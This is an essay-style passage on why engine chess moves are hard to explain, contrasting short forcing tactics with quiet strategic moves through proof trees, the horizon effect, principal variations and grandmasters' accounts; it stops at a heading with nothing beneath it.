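# Why some chess engine moves can be explained in words and others cannot: short forced lines and long-term quiet moves

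## What a chess engine tells a player, and what an explanation adds

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a chess position and returns a move, along with a score and a sequence of further moves. Engines have outplayed people for about two decades. Stockfish's documentation describes rating that engine on the human scale as almost impossible, because a person would first have to play it long enough to get a handful of draws and wins. Players at every level now study with engines, but they have to work out for themselves why a move is good. How hard that is depends very much on the move.

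Two moves from one game show how much engine moves vary in how easily they can be explained. In late 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins and no losses. *Frankenchess* (Keene, 2018), a column in *The Spectator*, printed part of one of the wins. On move 37 AlphaZero, playing White, put a rook on d1, where it attacked a black knight on d7. Black's queen stood directly behind the knight, and White's queen already attacked the knight from another side. If the knight stayed, White would take it. If it moved, the rook would take the queen. Black found nothing better than moving the knight to a square where it attacked White's queen. The rook took Black's queen, the knight took White's queen, and White then took a rook in the corner without losing anything in return. Anyone who plays through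 these three moves by White and two by Black can see why the rook went to d1.

Eleven moves earlier AlphaZero, already behind in material, had moved its queen to h1, in the corner of the board behind its own bishop. Keene calls this possibly the worst square available and explains that White wants to exchange the bishops that move on light squares. The exchange took place two moves later and won nothing. Keene doesn't mark a "key move" that lets White win material until move 36, and the game lasted 56 moves. His reason is correct, but it doesn't explain why the exchange should favour the side that is a piece down, or why the queen had to go to the corner to prepare it.

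The rook move has a short line, few sensible replies for Black, and a result that can be named in one phrase. The queen move has none of these, and it is not obvious which matters most.

### How an engine reaches a move

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described the basic scheme for a chess program before any computer had played a serious game. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) starts from the fact that chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program could in principle find out which by following every continuation to the end of the game and working backward, but there are far too many to follow. A position offers about 30 legal moves, a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120, so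 a program has to stop early and estimate the result.

The estimate is the job of the evaluation, the part of an engine that scores a position without playing it out further. In compact form, Shannon's sample formula is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. On the right-hand side, K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. Shannon called the smaller weights rough guesses.

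The search is the part that plays out possible continuations. It combines their scores by a rule called minimax: White picks the move that gives the highest score on the assumption that Black will pick the reply that gives the lowest. In Shannon's small example White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White plays the move worth +1. In symbols, White chooses the move Mᵢ that achieves

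maxᵢ minⱼ f(MᵢⱼMᵢP),

where MᵢⱼMᵢP is the position after White's move Mᵢ and Black's reply Mᵢⱼ. A deeper search alternates more maxima and minima. The sequence of moves that both sides choose under this rule is the principal variation.

Shannon saw that the evaluation fails during an exchange of pieces. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White looks nine points ahead for one ply (one move by one player; two plies make a full move). Shannon proposed following forceful lines until the position settles down before scoring it. Modern engines do the same. Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, lists a "quiescence search" that runs at the end of the main search until no winning tactical moves remain, and extensions that search further when one side gives check.

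To reach great depths, Stockfish discards or shortens most of its search tree. Several of the rules it uses to do this target moves that neither capture nor give check, on the assumption that such moves seldom improve a position much. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply on average, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. It returns to some of the discarded moves as the search deepens, but a reported depth of 40 does not mean that it has examined every line within 40 plies. Stockfish's developers acknowledge that it overlooks some short checkmates as a result.

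AlphaZero worked in broadly the same way but searched more selectively. Its neural network, a function whose numerical settings come from training, steered the search toward promising moves, so it examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, according to DeepMind (2018).

Neural networks have since replaced formulas like Shannon's inside Stockfish too. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal of the last hand-written evaluation to Stockfish 16, in June 2023. The network is far more accurate, but it returns a single number with no labelled parts, whereas a hand-written formula lets a reader see which term moved the score, such as an isolated pawn or a gain in mobility. Researchers who want explanations in words have gone back to hand-written formulas. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes building its first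 training explanations from engine search plus stock phrases for the features of such a formula.

### What the engine reports

Raw engine output is terse. *How to use Stockfish in command line*, on lucidar.me, reproduces sample output from a search to depth 10 from the start of the game. It ends with a best move (the king's pawn two squares forward), a score of 28 centipawns, and a principal variation of eleven plies: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 exd4 4.Nxd4 Nf6 5.Nxc6 bxc6 6.Bd3. The line is an ordinary opening in which each side loses a pawn and a knight, and nothing visible in the final position corresponds to 28 centipawns.

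A centipawn is one hundredth of a pawn, and a score of +100 once meant an advantage equivalent to an extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since rescaled the score so that +1.00 pawns corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, based on games Stockfish played against itself. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, has always calculated in probabilities. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the engine converted these to pawns because the standard protocol between engines and chess software requires that unit. A score is therefore a forecast of how games between engines would end, even though it is expressed in pawns.

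An engine may choose one move over another because of a tiny difference in score. In Hintze's forum thread *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis* (2026), another member, Erhard Henkes, posted Stockfish's output for a well-known opening position after a search of nearly 700 million positions. Castling scored 23 centipawns, with a forecast of 1.9% wins, 98% draws and 0.1% losses. The second-best move scored at least 14 centipawns, with 1.2% wins. For a player who wants to know why castling is better, this output provides a difference of at most nine centipawns and two lines of moves to compare.

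Scores can also mislead. In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler reviewed the final of an engine championship. In one game Stockfish, playing Black, scored the position after move 19 at 0.00, meaning equal. Sadler judged that White already had "an extremely serious advantage", and White won.

Stockfish also adds no commentary. Chess websites add the labels "blunder" and "brilliant" themselves, based on the engine's scores.

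### Forcing and quiet moves, tactics and strategy

A forcing move is a check, a capture or a direct threat that leaves the opponent few acceptable replies. Shannon called check the most forceful type of move, since the opponent can never answer it with a counter-attack, and concluded that lines beginning with a check are the easiest to calculate. A quiet move gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat. Programmers define quiet moves differently. Lichess, a free chess website, describes a usage for its engine tutorial in which captures, checks and promotions are tactical and every other move is quiet. AlphaZero's rook move to d1 would count as quiet by that rule, though it made an immediate threat to win material and gave Black almost no choice. The players' definition is the useful one for judging what people can follow.

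A tactical move relies on a short sequence of forcing moves with a concrete result, such as winning a rook, while a strategic move relies on lasting features of the position, such as a safer king or a bishop with more room, and its benefit comes later. Shannon defined these long-term features as ones that last for more moves than a player or machine calculates. The boundary therefore depends on who is calculating, and Shannon added that there is "no sharp line of division". Shannon estimated that a world champion could work out a combination 15 or 20 moves deep at best, and that amateurs seldom went past six or eight even when nearly every move was forced. Players ordinarily look less far ahead than that. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had masters choose a move while describing their analysis aloud, and in the session Shannon cites, the master examined sixteen lines, none longer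 than four and a half moves, and 44 positions in total.

Long-term and tactical reasons also turn into each other during play. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019), Peter Heine Nielsen, who headed world champion Magnus Carlsen's team of analysts, singles out a quiet rook move by White in another AlphaZero win over Stockfish. After this move, Black can only wait. Black would like to free the position by pushing a pawn to c5, but White would reply with a pawn advance and then give up a rook for a bishop, which "turns White's long-term prospects into an immediate tactical win". So part of the reason for the quiet move is a short forcing line. Stockfish avoided the pawn push, so the line was never played. It would not appear in a principal variation either, because a principal variation contains only best play and the pawn push would be a mistake.

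Strategic judgments are also easier to get wrong, or at least harder to convert into wins. Nielsen describes a 2019 game in which Carlsen's opponent, Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, was a pawn ahead and faced no immediate threats, "yet strategically he is lost", but Mamedyarov still drew the game.

### What an explanation can do

People want different things from an explanation of a chess move. Some want a justification, which shows that the move is good. Others want instruction, so they can find such moves themselves and play on correctly afterwards. Others may want a faithful report of what the engine computed.

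The puzzle about forced lines and quiet moves is about justifying moves and teaching players. Shannon remarked that a program's designer could always work out by hand which move it would choose, given an impractical amount of time. The result would be an enormous list of positions and scores, which would be nearly useless to a player. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) judge an explanation by whether its ideas distinguish good positions from bad ones, and set aside whether those ideas match the engine's internal reasoning.

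The line that justifies a move often teaches the player something too. Press and Golubev left forced checkmates out of their test positions because in such cases "the engine's mating line itself provides the explanation". In AlphaZero's game, the line that wins the rook justifies the move and also teaches a common pattern, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. For the queen move to h1, the useful advice and the justification are separate. "Exchange the light-squared bishops" gives a player something to aim for, but it does not establish that the move is good. A complete justification would be vastly larger because it would have to answer every reply Black might try. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, therefore test descriptions of strategy by whether players can use them, and stress the need to test them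 beyond the engine's main line, since opponents do not always follow it.

Players often ask why one move is better than another, and an answer to that question is called a contrastive explanation. Press and Golubev describe the question as asking what becomes true after one move but not after the alternative. In a 2019 game between Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, for instance, Anand pushed a pawn to d4 where Stockfish preferred c4. The explanation consists of motifs (nameable features such as a passed pawn or a restricted piece) that appear in the continuations of one move but not the other. Contrastive explanations suit engines, whose scores are useful mainly for ranking moves, and they also suit learners, who usually have another move in mind. For that reason, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* includes tempting errors in its explanations and shows why each is inferior.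 The errors come from Maia, a program that predicts what human players would do. A difference between two sets of positions can still be accidental, so contrastive explanations need testing.

There are three possible reasons why quiet moves are so often hard to explain. Every good move may have a concrete reason, but one that can only be found by looking deep enough. Some good moves may have no reason short enough for a person to take in. Or usable reasons may exist, but present explainers, human or machine, are not good enough to state them.

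More than one of these views can be true. Shannon's argument that every position is a win, a draw or a loss supports the belief in concrete reasons, but it doesn't limit how long those reasons can be. It also can't explain why one quiet move is better than another if both lead to a draw with perfect play, as both moves in Henkes's example very probably do. An exact evaluation would score them the same, and no depth of search would find a forced result that favours one of them. In that case, castling is better because of how it affects the chance that someone errs later. In a survey of explainable AI in chess, Björnsson (2024) argues that developers pursued playing strength and neglected programs that could give their reasons in human terms. If so, good explanations for quiet moves may be scarce partly because little work has gone into producing them.

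## What strong players say about moves they cannot explain

Grandmasters who study with engines have done much of the work of explaining engine moves, and few have done more than Matthew Sadler. Sadler (2025) writes on his website that most of the games he has analysed seriously since 2018 were between engines. In an interview with Derek Metcalf for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), Sadler said that online tools that flag a player's mistakes work very well for clear tactical blunders, and that this is enough for very weak players. Strong players rarely make such blunders, and Metcalf adds that their mistakes usually leave subtle long-term weaknesses.

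For those mistakes, a player needs more than a flag from the engine. Sadler discussed DecodeChess, a program that turns Stockfish's output into sentences, and found that it mixes one very good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones. He said engines can bring out the key points of a position, "but never the actual key point itself". Sadler doesn't doubt that quiet moves have reasons, but he has no tool that picks out the one that matters.

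He also said he would look for explanations in an engine's evaluation, because the search is "way too deep". But many of the initial judgements from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation were wrong and the search corrected them, so the readable part of the engine was not what made its moves good. Sadler finds Leela Chess Zero more promising. He puts it at roughly International Master strength, one title below grandmaster, even when it does not look ahead at all. That much skill without search suggests that good judgement of a position need not rest on a long line, though a person would still have to put that judgement into words.

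### Playing a position out many times

When a position puzzles Sadler, he has engines play many complete games from it, trying one move in some games and a different move in others. He then looks for patterns across the games. In one position he may notice that a side has to exchange queens, in another that it has to exchange rooks. He puts the pattern into words as his explanation and reuses it in similar positions. Sadler (2021) draws on thousands of such games in *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement*, where he argues that people cannot copy the depth or breadth of an engine's calculations but can summarise the results.

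In *Re-Engineering the Chess Classics*, Sadler and Giddins (2023) applied the method to 35 well-known games, including Mikhail Tal's win with Black against Mikhail Botvinnik in the sixth game of their 1960 world championship match. Engine games started from various points in that game showed a pattern in Black's play. When Black's king's rook was still on f8, the engines quickly advanced the pawn in front of it. When the rook had already moved away, they made small gains of space with other pawns before trying anything bigger. A player can learn and use this rule, but it comes from comparing games and can't be found in any single line of moves.

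The summarising takes a lot of work. Sadler's (2025) series of posts about one typical opening position had reached its seventh part by the end of September 2025. Seconds, the assistants who prepare players for world championship matches, do something similar. Sadler told The Gradient that their skill lies in translating the output of an engine rated about 3650 into something that works against a human opponent. He also recalled Peter Heine Nielsen saying that one of the Carlsen team's ideas came from reasoning that AlphaZero favoured one thing, so it might favour another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play the second idea. The team had evidently learned something general from AlphaZero's games, but it couldn't check its guess against the program because DeepMind never released it.

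### Disagreeing without reasons

Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, took a bleaker view in 2026. People can still disagree with engines, he told Theo Wait of Lichess about 25 minutes into a video interview, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". Cui and colleagues quote the remark to show how hard engine output is to interpret. Taken literally, though, it is about players being unable to explain why they disagree with the engine. A grandmaster who dislikes an engine's quiet move may have only a general impression against it, while the engine has a reply to every concrete objection. Seeing those objections refuted doesn't teach the grandmaster why the move is good.

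Elsewhere Anand describes players as having more moves than they can understand. In excerpts from the same interview published by Lichess, he says that engine suggestions take a player about 60% of the way in an unfamiliar opening but leave out many of the details and finesses. NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026) reports that he asked how anyone can make sense of 20 or 30 new conclusions a day. In ChessBase's *We're flooded with information, the key is making sense of it* (2026), he suggests that top players probably stand out by understanding a few things really well.

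Even before engines became strong, players could not always explain their moves. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2023), Anand recalled his training in the early 1990s, when computers were no use as opponents. He often found the correct move, "but if you pin me as to why, I didn't really know". He did not find those moves by calculating 40 plies and still couldn't explain them, which weakens the idea that engine moves are hard to explain only because their lines are long.

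Anand could also play a move that he only partly understood. Shortly before the fifth game of his 2008 match against Vladimir Kramnik, his second, Radosław Wojtaszek, showed him a rook move to c5 as an emergency solution in a line that Wojtaszek considered terrible. Wojtaszek had spent the night on the line. He gave one reason for the move, that the rook is active on c5, and assured Anand that it didn't lose immediately. When the position came up in the game, Anand didn't trust it, but he played the rook move because Wojtaszek had checked it, and he won after Kramnik blundered. When a whole opening was new to him, Anand played training games "to make up for the lack of understanding", then checked them with the computer and went deeper. This is close to Sadler's method, except that Anand played the games himself.

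### The case for digging deeper

*You CAN understand the engine*, an undated, anonymous post on the Lichess forum, argues that engine moves have no mysterious merits. According to the post, an unclear advantage soon turns into won material, so a player who follows the lines far enough will find the exact reason for the move. Many confusing lines also depend on a single overlooked move and make sense once the player sees it. The author regards shifting from general plans to concrete variations as a large part of becoming an advanced player.

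Jacob Aagaard, a grandmaster and trainer, makes a related case on the blog of the publisher Quality Chess. He argues that most of the moves people dismiss as "computer moves" are simply good moves, and that engines beat people chiefly because they do not miss things. One of his examples, a rook move to b5 that an engine pointed out in a 2012 game, was very hard to find but is easy to explain. The move captures nothing. Some players rated 2650, well above the usual grandmaster standard, failed to find it, while some rated 2300 succeeded. It works because the rook had no active role, and once it joins the attack Black has no good defence against the queen coming to g7.

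Aagaard partly blames how people use engines. He says they learn much more by trying out other moves and questioning the replies than by treating the engine as an oracle, which gives them only numbers. The grandmaster Luke McShane (2022) similarly admits in *Wetware* that his brain "goes to sleep" while Stockfish is running, and says that its answers don't stick unless he asks questions. A contributor to *Explainable chess analysis*, another Lichess forum thread, recommends questioning the engine by playing the puzzling move and then having the software skip the opponent's turn. The engine's next move shows what the quiet move was preparing.

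Digging like this often turns up something concrete. Keene's explanation of AlphaZero's queen retreat to h1, that White wants to exchange bishops, left much open, but Sadler gives a short line that explains part of the move's purpose. If Black develops the knight from b8 to d7, White gives up a pawn to draw Black's bishop away, then checks with the bishop in front of the queen. Within a few moves White wins back the sacrificed piece and makes two threats that Black cannot stop. So the queen move prevents Black from developing naturally. However, the line covers only one reply, and Black played differently in the game.

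Another test comes from the discussion under *You CAN understand the engine*, where one member offered an opening in which White is a piece down for two pawns and the engine develops a knight to c3. Other members found a concrete reason for the move. White's queen attacks a rook but cannot safely take it, because Black would reply with a bishop check that also exposes the queen to attack. The knight on c3 blocks that check. But Black can answer by protecting the rook, and another member's engine ranked a bishop check by White above the knight move. That member reported that neither move won a large amount of material in the lines the engine searched. The members had explained what the knight move does but did not settle whether it was the better one.

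In the Botvinnik–Tal game, the most instructive missed chance was a pawn move to a3. It attacks Black's queen on b4, but the queen can move to b3, so White seems at first to have gained little. Sadler and Giddins found that the queen then has very few squares, and that White can trap it by bringing a bishop to d1. If White plays a3 on move 18, Black can avoid the trap by retreating a rook. Sadler and Giddins give four engine games from there, all won by White, but only after 65 to 110 moves. The trap explains why Black has to retreat, but it takes a strategic judgement to explain why Black is so badly off afterwards. Sadler and Giddins' explanation is that the pawn move spoils the cooperation between Black's queen and rooks.

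One move later the pawn move is even stronger, and there are more lines to consider. After Black's queen goes to b3 and White's bishop to f3, Sadler and Giddins examine five replies by Black. White wins the queen in two of them, and attacks the king or wins material elsewhere in the others. "The queen gets trapped" is true and useful, but it covers only two of the five lines. Another member of the Lichess forum objected that no one can go through all the continuations at great depth, which makes the number of branches a problem as well as their length.

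Some advantages never lead to a gain of material. If Tal had played a pawn move on move 17 instead of his rook move, White would have had what the book calls a slight edge, but the engines drew that line after 75 moves. In another line White obtained "a pleasant white edge" and drew in 39. If best play leads to a draw in those positions, won material cannot be the reason the engines prefer White. Even a certain win may not follow a plan that people can understand, as the chess writer Tim Krabbé found with endgames that databases play perfectly.

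### Remembered cases and reasons found afterwards

Neither side of this dispute has a fair sample of moves. Sadler and Giddins favoured strategic and technical games, where the newer engines have most to add to what older ones showed, so their book contains many moves that are hard to explain. Aagaard collects exercises, which need solutions that a trainer can demonstrate, and this tends to exclude quiet moves whose advantage stays vague. Players also remember the moves that baffled them. Engines make ordinary quiet moves, such as castling and bringing out knights, in nearly every game, and nobody has counted how many of their quiet moves a grandmaster could explain at once. The testimony of Sadler and Anand is good evidence that hard-to-explain moves exist and trouble well-informed people, but it doesn't show how common those moves are.

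Evidence from correspondence chess would be useful here because players may use engines and have days for each move. The closest evidence in *Explainable chess analysis* is a contributor's secondhand claim that top correspondence players lose if they always play the engine's first choice, so they use their own judgement to choose among its good moves. That claim is about choosing moves rather than explaining them.

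Reasons that players find afterwards should also be treated with caution. In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, Sadler (2021) describes an engine game in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Black's opening moves were so odd that "a large part of me rebelled", Sadler writes, at the idea that Black stood well. Through analysis, he then found reasons he could put in plain words. Black's king had started on a square where it would normally arrive by castling, and the queen guarded squares that Black's pawn moves would otherwise have weakened. Anyone can check these facts on the board. But Sadler looked for them after he had learned from the analysis that Black was fine, and a strong player can probably find a few good points in most positions.

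Sadler has admitted that one explanation he found persuasive was wrong. In the Botvinnik–Tal game, the bishop of Tal, playing Black, attacked a rook on b1, and Botvinnik used a move to return the rook to a1. This convinced Sadler when he first saw the game, and for years afterwards, that Black stood well, because Black's pieces were becoming more active while White lost time. The engine analysis showed that those pieces had nothing useful to attack and that Botvinnik should have won.

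## Why a forced line can prove a move and a quiet move lacks such a proof

A plausible explanation like the one that misled Sadler is hard to check. A forced line is easier to check, because anyone can play through the moves that trap a queen and see whether the queen escapes. Researchers who write programs to solve games have worked out exactly what a complete check requires, and those requirements help explain why people so rarely have one for a quiet move.

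### What a proof has to contain

A game tree is a diagram in which each position branches into the positions reachable in one legal move. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers* (Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, 2012) defines a proof tree as a part of the game tree that establishes a win for one player. If that player is White, the proof tree contains at least one move wherever it is White's turn and every legal move wherever it is Black's turn, and all its branches end in wins for White. One move per turn is enough for White because White chooses which move to play, but the tree must include a reply to anything Black might do.

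The branches can also end in goals other than checkmate. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of tree for Go puzzles in which the goal is to make a group of stones safe from capture. A chess player can use "White wins a rook" as the goal. The tree then proves only that White wins a rook, and the belief that an extra rook wins the game comes from experience.

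Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, used a similar shortcut while proving that checkers is a draw with perfect play. Their program first treated positions with high enough scores as wins and those with low enough scores as losses. After finding a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and tried again, until only real wins and losses counted. Most chess players would treat an extra rook as a win, but not an advantage of 0.3 pawns, and nobody can confirm by looking at a position that it is worth 0.3 pawns.

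### How many lines a proof needs

The size of a proof depends on how many replies the opponent has at each turn. If there are r₁ replies at the first turn, r₂ at the second and so on up to the last turn, n, the number of separate lines is

L = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

The player's own moves add no lines, because the proof needs only one in each position. In a six-ply combination where the opponent has one possible reply, then two, then one, the proof has 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 lines, and the player has to know four moves.

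In a plan 20 plies long, the opponent has ten turns. If there are three reasonable replies at each turn, the proof has 3^10 = 59,049 lines, and the player needs a prepared move in 29,524 positions. These counts assume that someone has already dismissed the unreasonable replies. With 35 legal replies at every turn, the number of lines is 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15.

Programs that solve games keep a running count of this kind, called the proof number. It is the smallest number of end positions that the program still has to show are wins. The program computes it from the bottom of the tree upward:

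- where the player is to move, pn = the smallest pn among the positions that can follow;
- where the opponent is to move, pn = the sum of the pn of all the positions that can follow.

A forced reply leaves the proof number unchanged, because the sum has only one term. A line of forced replies can therefore be extremely long without widening the proof. Kishimoto and colleagues report that programs based on proof numbers have found checkmates of over a thousand moves in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

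Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example of a long line that people can work out. A former world champion, playing 20 games at once, sacrificed his queen and checkmated on the tenth move, a line of 19 plies. His first eight moves were all checks. The ninth was a pawn move that threatened mate, and Berliner lists Black's reply as "Any" because one rook move mates whatever Black does. Berliner expected nearly all masters to solve the position. He thought the hard part was imagining that a king hunt might work, because the line itself has few branches and is easy to follow.

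Multiplying the replies also tends to exaggerate the size of a proof, partly because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In checkers there are roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, but over 100 of them duplicate others. In an extreme case, Black might have three harmless moves available at every turn, and their order might not matter. Over ten turns, Black's 59,049 possible sequences of moves would then lead to only 66 different positions.

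The other reason is that many replies don't matter. When the program written by Shih and colleagues finds a winning answer to one reply, it works out which part of the board the win depends on. If the reply was outside that area, the same answer works against every other reply outside it, so the program can skip them. Shih and colleagues also trained the program to prefer quick wins. Of 20 small-board Go problems, the program solved all with both techniques, five when it only skipped replies, and none without either technique.

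Shih and colleagues needed the extra training because a program like AlphaZero will play any winning move, even if another wins sooner. Kishimoto and colleagues distinguish a solver, which has to find a "provably best" move, from a tournament program, which needs only a "probably best" one. Chess engines are tournament programs and don't choose moves for being easy to prove, so there is no reason to expect a short proof behind each move.

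A complete proof can also be useless to a learner. The stored part of the checkers proof has about ten million positions, each backed by a search of roughly ten million more, and its longest line is 154 plies long. The proof contains a strategy that never loses, but it may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, because proving a draw doesn't require that information.

A principal variation is, at best, a single path through a proof tree. In the six-ply combination it is one of two lines, and a player can usually work out the other, but in the 20-ply plan it is one of 59,049. An engine prints both in the same format, so the reader can't tell from the output that the first is nearly a whole proof and the second is a tiny sample. *You CAN understand the engine* advises following a line until the advantage turns into material. This shows one way the advantage could be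 converted, but when the tree is wide it doesn't establish that the opponent had no better defence.

### Why a slightly worse move has no refutation

A player who asks "why not that move?" is asking for a refutation, which is a proof tree with the roles reversed. It must include one good move for the opponent at each turn and cover every move the player might try. Kishimoto and colleagues call this a disproof tree.

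*On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (2024) uses "blunder" in a strict sense, to mean a move that worsens the result with perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. Every such blunder has a refutation in principle, and it is usually short for the blunders that players worry about most. If a move leaves the queen unprotected, the opponent takes it, and a few more moves show that the player gets nothing in return.

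When an engine scores a move 0.3 pawns below its first choice, the move may have no refutation of any length. That is the case if both moves lead to a draw with perfect play, as the two in Henkes's example very probably do. If the lower-scored move throws away a win, a refutation exists, but it may be as large as the trees described above. The engine has almost certainly not found it, since finding it would normally have made the gap between the two scores much larger.

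The player can try an alternative at any point in the engine's line for either move, and the engine will give another line with another score. Annotators wrote analysis like this before engines were strong. *Jan Timman (1951-2026)*, a page on the Chess History website, quotes a 1990 book in which the grandmaster and chess writer Andrew Soltis promises not to bore readers with "two pages of sub-variations" on why one quiet move is slightly better than another. He complained that annotators who did so might never explain why a move was good.

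### When the benefit lies beyond the search

Berliner pointed out that once the search stops, anything the evaluation cannot detect in the final position "does not exist as far as the program is concerned". He called the resulting mistakes the horizon effect and described two forms of it.

The negative horizon effect occurs when a program delays a loss until it falls outside the search and then treats the loss as avoided. In one of Berliner's examples, the program plays White and searches three plies ahead, and Black is about to trap White's bishop with a pawn. White advances a pawn that Black will capture. These two plies push the loss of the bishop past the end of the search, so White gives up a pawn and still loses the bishop. Berliner had seen programs make five or six such moves in a row.

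The positive horizon effect occurs when a program takes a small gain within its search and misses a larger one beyond it. In another example, again with a three-ply search, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once wins a knight for the pawn, but White must then checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. White would do better to bring the bishop to a new square in two quiet moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promote the pawn to a queen. The program pushes the pawn at once because its search ends before the new queen appears.

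A modern engine would solve both positions immediately, but some benefits will lie beyond any search, however deep. Berliner therefore argued that looking further ahead couldn't fix the problem. When an engine plays a good quiet move whose benefit lies beyond its search, its preference for that move has to come from the evaluation. The principal variation ends in a position with a high evaluation, which the reader has to take on trust because the search produced no line that justifies it.

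The evaluation may itself involve some calculation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero without its search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the changed position.

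When they did this to the square where the player's second move would land, the network became much less likely to choose the right first move. The average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Changing most other squares had far less effect. They also trained a simple program that identified the player's best second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker traces of moves up to seven plies ahead and evidence that the network considers more than one line.

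An evaluation can therefore depend on short lines that the engine never reports. Printing those lines might help explain some tactical moves. It is less clear that this would help with quiet moves, because both studies used puzzles with a single winning move, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### How best play hides the idea behind a move

Some ideas are missing from the principal variation even though the engine can easily find them. A famous example comes from the English grandmaster Nigel Short's win over Jan Timman in Tilburg in 1991. Short, playing White, had his queen on f6, close to Black's king on g8, and two rooks on the only open file. The queen could give checkmate on g7 if another piece protected it there, and Short used his king for this. From move 31 the king walked from g1 to h2, g3, f4 and g5, in the middle of the board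 with most of the pieces still in play, and Timman resigned before it reached h6.

The Free Press Journal's *Chess: A Walk To Remember* explains why Black could do so little. The rook on f8 had to protect the pawn on f7, or White's queen would help give checkmate there. Timman's other rook moved away and came back while White's king advanced. According to The Independent, if Black takes a rook with the bishop at the end, White's king goes to h6 and mate follows. If Black instead moves the king to h7 to keep White's king out, White's queen takes the pawn on g6 with check. The idea can be explained in one sentence: the king walks to h6 to support the queen, and Black's pieces are too tied up to stop it.

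*Finding Threats and Piece Manoeuvres with Engines*, by the Lichess user jk_182, describes an attempt to extract plans from engine lines automatically. The method looks for a line in which one piece moves several times in a row and reports the square where it ends up. In a common opening, it explains a knight's modest move to d2 as a step towards e3 or g3. jk_182 expected it to find Short's king march too, but Stockfish's main line leaves out the rest of the march after the king's second step. The line runs 31.Kh2 Ra8 32.Kg3 Qxd7, and Black's last move gives up the queen for a rook.

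Giving up the queen is the better defence, although Black is still losing. To a reader, however, White seems to move the king twice and Black then seems to give up the queen for no reason. Black does so to avoid checkmate, but the line leaves out the branch that contains the mate. If Black makes the waiting moves that Timman made, mate comes on the eleventh ply after the king starts its march, which is not deep for a modern engine. The march is hard to find in the output because of how the engine selects the line it prints, and a deeper search would not restore it.

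A principal variation contains only best play, so a plan appears in it only if the opponent has nothing better than to allow it. The more dangerous the plan, the more the opponent will give up to stop it. In a discussion of the article on Lichess, jk_182 notes that people seldom give up so much material without getting some activity in return. Engines often do, because they calculate that they will lose the material anyway.

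The purpose of a prophylactic move, which stops something the opponent would otherwise do, disappears from engine lines for the same reason. Once the move is played, the opponent's plan no longer works, so the opponent does something else. The principal variation then shows a quiet move followed by play that seems unrelated to it. A full proof tree for Short's king march would include Timman's waiting moves, because it includes every reply. One way to recover the purpose of a quiet move is therefore to look at replies that the engine scores as bad.

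### Letting one side pass

The null-move test is a simple way to find the purpose of a quiet move by making one side pass. A Lichess forum contributor recommended skipping the opponent's turn after the move to see what it prepares. To see what the move prevents, the player returns to the position before it and passes instead of playing it. The opponent's best continuation is then a good candidate for what the move was meant to stop. In both cases, one pass replaces all the replies that a proof would have to cover, and a short line usually reveals any immediate threat.

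A slow plan appears in full only if the opponent passes more than once. After Short's king reaches h2, it still needs four more steps before the queen can give mate on g7, so Black would have to pass five times to reveal the whole plan. After a single pass, Black can still give up the queen as before. One reader in the Lichess discussion suggested making "nothing moves" for Black, such as moving the bishop back and forth between a8 and b7. Shih and colleagues describe a similar problem in Go, where some programs have to try two passes in a row to expose a two-move threat and guess when this is worth doing.

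If the opponent passes several times, a player can carry out almost any plan, including many that one sensible reply would stop. Berliner proposed moving White's king around the board with no replies from Black to see whether the king could reach a useful square. This is a good way to find a plan, but someone still has to check it against real replies.

The test can also miss the point of a move completely. In zugzwang, which occurs mostly in endgames, a player would be fine if allowed to pass but has to make a damaging move. If a quiet move is meant to put the opponent in zugzwang, letting the opponent pass removes the problem the move created, so the move seems to achieve nothing. The test also helps little when a move slightly improves the position without preparing anything definite, because after a pass the engine may make another small improvement that is just as hard to explain.

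### Long lines with goals that people can name

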